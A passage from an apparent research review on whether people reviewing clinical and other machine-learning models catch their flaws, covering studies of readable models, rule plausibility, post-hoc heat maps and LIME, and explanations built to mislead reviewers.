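Up to seven functions that contradicted medical knowledge therefore stayed in the model. One of the removed functions was for haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Doctors expect risk to rise as this share falls, but the model raised the risk between about 25% and 28.5% and lowered it on either side. The function for age, one of the two most important single-variable functions, stayed in although it peaked at 60 for no obvious reason.

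The three reviewers noticed no disparities, which is weak evidence that none existed. Most of the curves concerned laboratory values and vital signs, which don't show who receives worse care. The original variables included the patient's sex, but the selection program had dropped it. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that this program may also have discarded important confounders, which the reviewers could not have detected.

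The best catch concerned partial thromboplastin time, the number of seconds blood takes to clot in a laboratory test. One curve lowered the predicted risk for patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From the histograms, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The low-risk range was an artefact of how staff had previously measured clotting time in heart surgery patients, so the pattern would not hold for future patients. The team removed all five clotting-time curves.

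Nobody had raised this problem before the review, although a senior physician who knew the database well had helped prepare the variables. Its discovery supports the claim that readable models expose errors, but the reviewers needed the histograms and knowledge of how their own hospital measured clotting, as well as the curve. A doctor from another city would probably have missed the problem. A program that compared each variable's values year by year might have flagged the change without any medical knowledge.

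The team reported that its members tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was harder to understand, they trusted more that the algorithm had found something useful and found removal harder to justify, so their scrutiny was weaker. The team did remove all five two-variable maps because it couldn't interpret them, but it removed only five of the twelve single-variable curves for that reason.

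The reviewers also struggled to judge one variable at a time, since doctors normally weigh many measurements together with the patient's history. Most functions showed at least one of the problems to some degree, and many decisions could have gone either way. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that other reviewers would often have decided differently, which fits the near-zero agreement in the 2020 test. They couldn't check this because the three reviewers made each decision together.

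Nobody knew in advance which of the 85 functions were flawed, so the review's hit rate and false alarm rate can't be calculated. The model's accuracy doesn't show whether the team removed the right ones either. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that the AUC on held-back patients rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the review, but removing the five maps can account for the whole gain, because the AUC was 0.681 before the program added them. Removing the 13 single-variable curves made no visible difference, even though the held-back patients were among the most recent, whom the change in clotting tests should have affected. This shows that the curves added little accuracy, not that they were wrong. A further test on American data doesn't help, because the researchers retrained the model there instead of testing the version the team had approved.

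### How a visible formula made an error harder to correct

If reviewers miss flaws mainly because models are opaque, showing people the formula should help them notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some could see its formula and others saw only its predictions. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between these groups came from seeing the formula.

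The shorter version of the formula used two variables, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It ignored the number of bedrooms. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so its predicted price was far too high.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-variable formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it. But on the invented apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. Their estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were also further from the actual sale price, and a comparison group with no model did better than both groups. A second experiment with 750 people used prices one-tenth as high, in case New York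 prices had confused participants from elsewhere, and the results were much the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they heard about any model. They then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, those who saw the formula corrected the errors about as well as the others. Perhaps they had noticed the odd number of bathrooms while nothing distracted them. But the screen also now showed people their own earlier estimate when they made their final one. In the first two experiments it had shown their guess of what the model would predict, which could pull them towards the model's inflated price.

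The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between these explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so that guess couldn't influence them. Half of them saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among people who didn't see the message, those shown the formula corrected the error less than those who weren't. The message led participants to correct more, and among those who saw it, the formula made no significant difference. This suggests that the extra numbers had drawn attention away from the apartment. Such a message requires a person or program to identify the unusual cases, which the researchers could do here because they had designed them.

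These results carry over only partly to doctors who approve rules. The participants were laypeople who priced one apartment at a time, and nobody asked them whether $350,000 per bathroom was a sensible rule. An experienced estate agent might have objected at once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, and they noted that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The visible formula therefore hindered participants who were using it to price an apartment, but it helped the researchers look for weaknesses in the rule, which is closer to what doctors do when they approve one.

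Information overload could be worse, however, when experts are asked to approve rules. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight coefficients of a longer formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The Münster team had 85 functions to inspect.

### Professionals who worked with faulty data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues tested eleven data scientists at a large technology company, whose job is to find faults in models. The researchers introduced several faults into census records about income and trained models on the altered data. Each data scientist then explored a model and answered questions about it. Six had the charts of an additive model, and five had post-hoc explanations of an opaque one.

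The researchers created one fault by replacing the true age of 10% of the people with high incomes with the average, 38, imitating a common way of filling gaps in data. This made predicted income spike at age 38, much like the spikes Chen and colleagues found in hospital data. Although a question pointed participants to the relationship between age and income, only four of the eleven expressed doubt about it. Three noticed that two variables recorded the same information about education, and three questioned arbitrary bands of working hours. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

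The participants caught 11 of a possible 44 faults of these four kinds, a hit rate of 25%. Kaur and colleagues scored generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any call for more testing, as a catch. Participants did much better on two broader problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve it. But the questions came close to revealing both problems. Nobody reviewed a clean version of the data, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

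On average, the data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who used the additive model said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The Münster reviewers had noticed the same tendency in themselves.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive charts, but they did not rate it less ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready. People with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings. Understanding the charts therefore seems to help, though it isn't enough. However, a correlation can't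 show that teaching people to read charts would make them more critical.

The survey also shows that comprehension scores depend heavily on the type of question. When participants were asked to explain in their own words what the score on a single variable's chart meant, 1.9% answered accurately and another 7.5% were partly accurate. The Münster doctors might also have done worse on open questions than they did on yes-or-no statements.

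Data scientists are experts in models and data, and most of these faults concerned the data. A labour economist might have noticed sooner that earnings don't jump at 38 and drop again at 39. The results are therefore better evidence about developers than about doctors or credit officers. But institutions often rely on developers to find such faults before a domain expert sees the model.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether charts make people careless. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data with two of the faults, the false ages and the duplicated education variable, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had an opaque model with no ready-made explanations and had to make their own charts, with some help. They answered 59% of the questions correctly and took about 20 minutes. People given ready-made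 charts of an additive model answered 44% correctly in about four minutes, and those given an interactive version of the charts answered 41% correctly.

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The users of ready-made charts scored barely above that. Their mistakes were mainly options that looked obviously right on the chart, so they weren't guessing at random. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people settle for the first answer that seems good enough.

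The experiment can't separate the effect of the charts from the effect of the time and effort people spent. The group without charts may have done better because it had to work through the data. In sign-off, a clear chart could lead reviewers to stop too early. The Münster team, by contrast, had to describe each function and check it against a list of problems before giving a verdict.

### Clinical models with planted flaws

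Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used the records of a large stroke trial to build a set of models in which they knew which ones were flawed. They trained eight clean models to predict death or disability. Four were readable, two of them logistic regressions and two additive models, and the other four were opaque. From each they made three copies and planted one flaw in each copy, by adding a term to the model's equation:

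flawed log-odds = original log-odds + planted term

In one type of copy, the term lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients by one point of log-odds, for example from 20% to about 8%. Another type reversed the effect of an established risk factor, as in the asthma rule. The third added a sudden jump or drop at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

The reviewer was an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of a doctor. It could not see any model's formula or curves and had to work out the logic by requesting predictions for invented patients. It reviewed each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had a planted flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 reviews of flawed models (96%). All three misses involved one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed a fairly weak risk factor. A program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws,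 but its programmers knew which three types to look for and had given it a list of established risk factors. The AI model's instructions also named the three types, so neither result shows how well a reviewer would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

The high hit rate came with many other objections. The AI model listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 reviews of clean models, so a hospital that rejected every model with a listed problem would have rejected nearly all the sound ones. Across all reviews, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test for a real and sizeable problem. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but very small, typically a step of 0.15 points, which would raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%. Additive models attracted the most reports, more than 22 per review, because their curves consist of many small steps. The Münster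 doctors faced the same difficulty, since most of their curves looked slightly wrong somewhere. But when the AI model found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in all but one case, so it could usually tell a serious fault from a trivial one.

These rates can't be assumed to hold for human experts. An AI model can request thousands of predictions and compare them systematically, which no doctor would do by hand, but it doesn't know how a particular hospital measures clotting time. The planted flaws were also large, and they didn't arise from how the hospitals had treated patients or recorded data. Because Liu and Yang have published the models and the key to the flaws, other researchers could redraw the readable models with the flaws included and show them, mixed with clean versions, to stroke doctors. They could then calculate each doctor's hit rate and false alarm rate directly.

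## Whether a plausible rule is a correct rule

Reviewers usually have no data to test a learned rule against and judge it by whether it makes sense. This helps only if sensible rules are more likely to be correct than odd ones. Otherwise, reviewers may approve bad rules because they look familiar and reject good ones that seem strange.

### The rules neurologists were willing to follow

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) sought a short rule for spotting early dementia. The data came from an Alzheimer's registry and included scores on two standard tests, in which patients had to, for example, give the date and recall an address they had heard a few minutes earlier. The algorithm produced decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule that fits a patient determines the classification. The first rule in one list classified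 patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

Conditions like these contradict the design of the tests, which treat wrong answers as signs of impairment. Pazzani and colleagues explain that the algorithm chooses each further condition using only the patients who meet the earlier ones, and a chance pattern can look informative in a group that small. Often several conditions fit about equally well, and the algorithm happens to pick an odd one. The researchers therefore added monotonicity constraints, so that wrong answers and greater age could count only towards impairment and more schooling only against it. Over 50 random splits of the data, the constrained lists classified 90.7% of held-back patients correctly and the unconstrained lists 90.6%.

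Two neurologists then rated how willing they would be to use the lists in screening, scoring 16 of each kind from 0 to 10. The first, who had worked on the project for about a year, gave the constrained lists an average of 5.56 and the others 3.25. The second, who didn't know the project's aim, gave averages of 2.38 and 0.25.

The neurologists could clearly tell the two kinds of list apart, but the difference they responded to barely affected how many patients the lists classified correctly. If accuracy is the standard, their extra reluctance about the unconstrained lists was unwarranted. But they may have been applying another standard, since under the list above, remembering the date can move a patient from "normal" to "impaired", which a doctor would find hard to defend however accurate the list is on average. The test patients also came from the same registry as the training patients,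 so the sensible lists might still be more accurate for patients from elsewhere.

The expected directions did carry some information. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every constraint, so that greater age counted against dementia, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, to 88.1%, although a neurologist would presumably find the resulting lists absurd. Backward logic can therefore reduce accuracy very little, so a reader's sense of what is plausible is useful here.

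A 2001 follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, added a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing on average to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. So developers can often make a rule acceptable without making it less accurate. But this also makes acceptance weaker evidence that a rule is correct. In earlier work that Pazzani and colleagues cite, a computer search found more than 25,000 decision trees that fitted the same 20 examples perfectly. The trees can't all be right about new cases, and a developer who searches among them will probably find one that experts like.

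### Why longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested what makes a rule plausible when accuracy is roughly equal. In their mushroom data, one algorithm learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, which was true of all 2,160 foul-smelling specimens. A differently tuned algorithm learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, which was true of all 2,192 specimens that fitted the description. The second rule is little better as a predictor, but it describes the mushroom in more detail, as a field guide would.

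A well-known psychological experiment shows how detail can persuade. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Tversky and Kahneman found that 85% chose the second. Since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller,

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

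The extra detail makes the description fit Linda better but also makes it less probable. This conjunction effect applies only partly to decision rules. Adding "and age is over 80" to "if oxygen is low, treat as high risk" can't increase the number of patients the rule covers, but it may well increase the share for whom the rule is right. Preferring the longer rule is a mistake if the extra condition adds nothing, or if the reader overlooks how few patients it still covers.

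Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people recruited online which rule in a pair was more plausible, and collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. They measured the link between rule length and preference with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the two rise together perfectly. Participants favoured longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents or film ratings.

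Some of this preference came from misreading the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, and a reader who takes a rule that way will think each added condition makes the rule cover more cases. The researchers repeated two of the tests with a stricter entry quiz that checked the logical meaning of "and". The failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Among those who passed, the preference for long rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The stricter quiz may also have screened out careless participants, so misreading may not explain the whole change.

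In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules with a higher success rate (0.24) but gave no clear weight to the number of films. In one pair, the shorter rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995 (52%). The longer rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The usual margins of error are about 3 and 13 points respectively, so the difference is no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate. Longer rules tend to have higher success rates but cover fewer cases, so readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to favour rules whose success rates are inflated by chance.

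Fürnkranz and colleagues also asked people how relevant each condition in a rule seemed. Except for the traffic rules, a rule's plausibility depended most on the condition that seemed most relevant. A reviewer might therefore accept "if oxygen is low and the patient arrived on a Tuesday" because low oxygen seems relevant.

These participants were laypeople, and the researchers had chosen subjects in which they could follow a rule but not reliably judge whether it was true. Experts have more knowledge to draw on. When Pazzani's neurologists rated dementia rules, their ratings depended much more on how many conditions counted evidence in the wrong direction than on how many conditions there were. But experts can also want more detail than prediction requires. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred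 a model that listed evidence for and against from every variable. In later work by Gamberger and Lavrač, doctors found rules more plausible when the researchers displayed supporting factors beside them that weren't part of the rules. A developer could therefore win approval for a rule by changing what is displayed with it, while leaving the rule itself the same.

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, draw on general psychology to describe twenty tendencies that could distort how people read rules. Few of these effects have been tested on learned rules. The reiteration effect, in which people find a statement more believable after seeing it repeatedly, should matter for long lists. A method such as RuleFit can produce many overlapping rules, so a dubious condition may gain credibility because it appears in several of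 them.

Confirmation bias can also lead people to accept a wrong rule. In one task, people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 by proposing further sequences. Many propose only sequences that fit their guess, such as 3, 5, 7, and so miss that the rule is "ascending numbers". A doctor who checks a rule by recalling patients who fit it makes the same mistake. Kliegr and colleagues suggest stating results as counts (such as "80 of 100 films"), removing redundant rules, and asking readers for evidence against a rule as well as for it. They caution that these remedies need further validation.

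### Explaining a result and its opposite

A reviewer who can explain why a rule should hold will feel more confident in it. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed that such an explanation may be weak evidence. Reviewing *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War, he listed several supposed findings, with reasons a reader might give for them, before disclosing that the study had found the opposite in every case. One was that better-educated men had more psychological symptoms, supposedly because intellectuals are less stable than ordinary people. Another was that men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities because they were used to hardship.

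This was only a demonstration for readers, but Slovic and Fischhoff tested a related effect in an experiment in 1977. They described scientific studies to participants and asked how likely a first result was to recur in further trials. Participants who were told that a result had occurred rated it more likely to recur than those who only imagined that it might occur. Asking participants how they would have explained the opposite result reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

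A learned rule also reaches the reviewer as a known result. The pneumonia doctors had a good explanation for why asthma lowered the risk of death, but they would have found a higher risk even easier to explain. The Münster team noticed that it tended to invent reasons for curves. An institution could measure this tendency by giving some reviewers a rule and others the same rule with its direction reversed. If both groups approve at the same rate, their approval does not protect against rules whose direction is wrong.

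### The three-marker rule for COVID-19

*An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented a small decision tree that almost any doctor would have found sensible. Algorithms selected three markers from the blood samples of 485 patients in the Wuhan region: lactic dehydrogenase (LDH), lymphocytes and high-sensitivity C-reactive protein. High LDH, which contributed most to the predictions, is a sign of tissue breakdown and occurs in lung diseases such as pneumonia, so the rule agreed with existing medical knowledge. Yan and colleagues reported that the markers predicted death or survival more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy. They called the result a "simple and intuitive clinical test" but said the procedure would need repeating as more data arrived (quoted in Asian Scientist, *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19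 Death Risk*, 2020).

The tree's weaknesses were in its data. Only 13 of the 110 patients in the separate test group died. When other researchers retrained the tree 1,000 times on random parts of the training data, it identified from 8 to all 13 of those deaths, and between 52% and 81% of its predictions of death were correct. Every version used the same three markers, so a doctor would have had no medical reason to prefer one to another. The main test also used each patient's latest complete blood sample, but a doctor deciding whom to prioritise has only the earliest ones.

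The proportion of patients who died also differed greatly between the groups. It was 45% in the training data (159 of 351) and 12% in the test group. Suppose a rule correctly labels 90% of the patients who die and 90% of those who survive. The share of its death predictions that come true is then

- 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 88% where 45% of patients die
- 0.12 × 0.9 / (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.1) = 55% where 12% die

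The rule and its medical rationale stay the same, but the share of its death predictions that are correct falls from nearly nine in ten to little more than half. A hospital that used the rule to allocate scarce beds would need to know its own death rate, which isn't in the tree.

Researchers elsewhere soon tested the rule on their own patients, including Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues in the Netherlands, in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*. Dupuis and colleagues examined its use in intensive care and reported "limited applicability" in the title of their 2021 reply. The rule was not unusual in this. When researchers tested nine published COVID-19 models on European intensive care patients, the AUCs were only 0.53 to 0.70, and the lowest was barely better than guessing.

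Some models developed in China performed well abroad, so a reviewer couldn't have rejected the tree just because it came from Wuhan. Practical obstacles were also hard to foresee. Yan and colleagues expected any hospital to be able to collect the three markers easily, but in one test of several outside models, missing laboratory results prevented a prediction for 27% of patients on average.

### Clinical rules that doctors used before validation

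Doctors were adopting plausible rules too early long before machine learning. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) collects examples from emergency care. It is a physician's case against such rules, but it cites studies for most of its claims. Doctors widely used PECARN, a rule for deciding which children with head injuries need a scan, before anyone had published a validation study. They have used Ranson's score for pancreatitis for decades, apparently without validation. Morgenstern used the RASP score, which estimates the risk of HIV after a needle injury, with many patients before discovering that its only traceable source doesn't explain how the score was derived.

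The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for patients who have fainted, did worse in later tests than in the original studies. It originally identified 96 to 98% of patients who went on to have a serious problem, but only about 90% in three external validations and 74% in a fourth. One of these studies included many patients whose problem had become obvious while they were still in the emergency department. When they were excluded, leaving the patients for whom doctors needed the rule, it identified only 69% of those with a serious problem.

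Rules adopted early are not always bad. PECARN later proved about as good as doctors' judgment at finding important head injuries, though it would have sent more children for scans. Two rival rules that hospitals had also used, CATCH and CHALICE, would have doubled or tripled the number of scans while missing more injuries than doctors did. Morgenstern also cites a review of 131 studies of decision aids. Only 15 compared the aid with clinical judgment, and the aid outperformed the doctors in two of those.

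Morgenstern explains that researchers often begin by asking experienced doctors which factors matter, then use statistics to keep the strongest. Such a rule will seem plausible to doctors because it consists of their own ideas, so their approval adds little independent evidence. A rule that keeps only some of what doctors consider is also unlikely to outperform them.

### Odd rules that predict well

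The unconstrained dementia lists show the harm in the opposite error, rejecting an accurate rule because it looks odd. In earlier work by the same group, every learning method tried, including rule learners, was more accurate than the usual screening practice of applying a cut-off to the total test score. The second neurologist still gave the unconstrained lists an average of 0.25 out of 10, effectively rejecting them. Constraints solved the problem here because equally accurate lists with sensible directions happened to exist. Where no such alternative exists, rejecting the odd rule means keeping a less accurate method.

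Fürnkranz and colleagues report a similar pattern among ordinary users. In an earlier study, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to the rule that it does if it is linked to at least one music record and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules separated good cities from bad ones well. The second probably worked because rich, well-known cities have more companies and music records, and more entries in DBpedia, the database built from Wikipedia that supplied the counts. It might fail if editors documented poorer cities more thoroughly. A reader who distrusted this rule could therefore underestimate its accuracy but still be right that it is fragile, and only a test on later data would show whether it holds up.

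### Which flaws look wrong to a reader

Most of the flaws described at the start of the report can appear in a rule that a reader would question or in one that a reader would accept. The examples below are invented, except for the asthma rule and the COVID-19 tree.

| Flaw | A form that looks wrong | A form that looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts domain knowledge | Missed payments lower the risk of default | A rule that repeats a mistaken belief common among experts |
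| Missing condition | Give a blood thinner to everyone with chest pain | Give potassium whenever potassium is low |
| Unintended logical consequence | Two adjacent clauses that openly conflict | Several prudent clauses that together stop a pump from ever starting |
| Miscoded or missing data | A weight of exactly 70 kg lowers the risk | If no allergy is on record, penicillin is safe (but nobody asked) |
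| Hidden confounder | Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia | Attending yearly check-ups lowers the risk of death (but the sickest can't attend) |
| Pattern that holds at one site | Admission on a Tuesday lowers the risk | High LDH predicts death, with a cut-off learned in one region |
| Proxy | A postcode on a list loses 15 points | Less than two years at an address loses 10 points (but this mostly affects recent immigrants) |

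Checking a rule for plausibility works best against the first flaw, provided that the experts' own beliefs are right. Clinicians sometimes misjudge risks, and a rule that shares their error looks especially sound to them. Whether experts catch the other flaws depends largely on whether the error happens to produce an odd rule, as it did with asthma. If a confounder exaggerates a relationship they already know, the rule seems to confirm what they believe.

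Reviewers need other evidence for the entries in the right-hand column. For example, they could check the LDH cut-off against local patients' results and the address rule against figures on who has recently moved.

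## Whether explanations of opaque models reveal their flaws

Nobody can read a deep neural network as reviewers could read the models discussed so far, so its developer may offer a post-hoc explanation, usually a heat map over an image or a list of the variables that mattered most. This helps only if the explanation matches what the model does and the reviewer can recognise the model's flaws from it.

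### How programs produce heat maps and importance lists

To make a heat map of an X-ray, a program calculates how much the model's score for a diagnosis would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂score / ∂xᵢ|

The program then gives the most important pixels the strongest colours. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does a similar calculation for patterns that the network detects over larger areas, so it marks patches instead of single pixels.

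Importance lists often come from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of one case, for instance by deleting words from a message, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, and the weights become the list. In an example from the University of Washington's *LIME* page, a model gives a message from an internet discussion group a 57% probability of being about atheism. LIME attributes 0.14 of this to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message's technical header. Deleting the two words should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the model's prediction for the shortened message is close to that.

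Either kind of explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes how the model reached its prediction. A heat map measures the effect of tiny changes, and when the model is already almost certain, this effect is close to zero even for pixels that matter. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that some heat-map methods barely depend on the network's upper layers, so they could produce much the same picture for a network that had learned something else. LIME's weighted sum describes the model only near one case, and it can give weight to the wrong variable when several change together. But LIME does well in simple conditions. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on text models whose important words they knew, it recovered more than 90% of those words.

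### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations expose flaws comes from an experiment in the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the parts of the image that led to each prediction. After that, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow.

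Several conditions made this flaw easy to find. Snow is visible and has a familiar name, and the model relied on almost nothing else. The ten photographs shown to the students included a husky on snow and a wolf without it, both misclassified. The students knew from their studies that models learn such shortcuts, and the researchers asked them directly how the model told the animals apart. Nearly half had guessed the answer before they saw any explanation. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Nobody reviewed a sound model, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

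A less famous experiment in the paper is better evidence that explanations help. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two models to distinguish messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. They trained one on the full messages, including headers and authors' names, and the other on a cleaned version. The first model classified more held-back messages correctly (94.0% against 88.6%) but fewer websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so someone relying on an ordinary accuracy test would have picked the wrong model. People recruited online, who knew a little about religion, compared explanations of the two models and were good at picking the one that would work better on new material.

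In a follow-up, other online workers went through the worse model and deleted words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, the model did much better on the websites. Each sequence of three rounds took about 11 minutes of work. None of this required expertise, because anyone can see that "NNTP" has nothing to do with atheism.

Clinical models can have flaws of this kind too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables that nobody had selected beforehand. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. A doctor could tell from the variable's name alone that the prediction would go wrong if the hospital changed how it arranged religious visits.

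### Flaws that nobody suspects in advance

Adebayo and colleagues studied the case where the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. To test such cases, they trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after altering the training images of one class by adding a text tag or stripes, or by blurring the background.

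They then checked whether each model had learned the shortcut. They added the tag to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many it now placed in the class associated with the tag. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of the images moved to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% did. This gave them flawed and sound models whose true logic they knew.

The researchers scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the planted signal, where 1 means identical. For flawed models of hand X-rays, four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the image contained the tag, so the maps pointed to it fairly well. For the blurred background, the same methods scored 0.13 to 0.21.

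Heat maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it. For the dog photographs, maps of flawed models scored 0.71 to 0.88 and maps of sound models scored 0.73 to 0.81. A bright patch over a tag therefore doesn't show a reviewer that the model depends on it. A more reliable test is adding the tag to other images and seeing whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to classify their models.

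Both that test and finding the tag on a heat map require someone to suspect the tag first. To find it on a heat map, the reviewer has to examine an image that contains the tag and ask about the class it indicates. On images without the tag, the flawed models' heat maps gave no clear warning. If 2% of images carried a tag (an invented figure), a reviewer who inspected 20 images at random would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no tag.

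Adebayo and colleagues found a similar limit in TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with tags. When the researchers tested for the flaws, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms about sound models. But the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist bones, were much the same for flawed and sound models, so TCAV would reveal the tag only to someone who thought to test for it.

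The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
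|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the flawed model. But unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concept scores did get some information from them. They gave the flawed model a lower median rating of 3 and still gave the sound model a 4. However, a 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop a deployment. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models a median of 3, which looks like general caution rather than an ability to tell them apart. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores gave the flawed model a median below 3.

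A competing paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the information in an explanation from what a reviewer can learn from it. Flawed and sound models can produce measurably different heat maps on ordinary images. But unlike the online workers who compared the two religion models, a hospital that buys one model has no sound version to compare it with.

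### Explanations that agree with the model and hide its reasons

An explanation can omit even a flaw that every reviewer would recognise. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the jail terms and missed court dates. It correctly predicted whether defendants would flee or commit a new crime in 83% of held-back cases.

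Forty-one students took part in this stage, in four groups of about ten. The model was itself a set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it directly to one group. The other three groups each saw a different explanation of the model, also in the form of if-then rules. Each student answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
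|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. The students' written reasons confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender. They had also read a notice that the explanations showed only correlations. The three explanations had almost the same fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's predictions, so fidelity could not be used to tell which ones were misleading.

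Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement isn't enough. Suppose two variables always have the same value, so that x₁ = x₂, and reviewers approve of x₁ but not of x₂. Then compare

model: "risky" if x₂ ≥ 0
explanation: "risky" if x₁ ≥ 0

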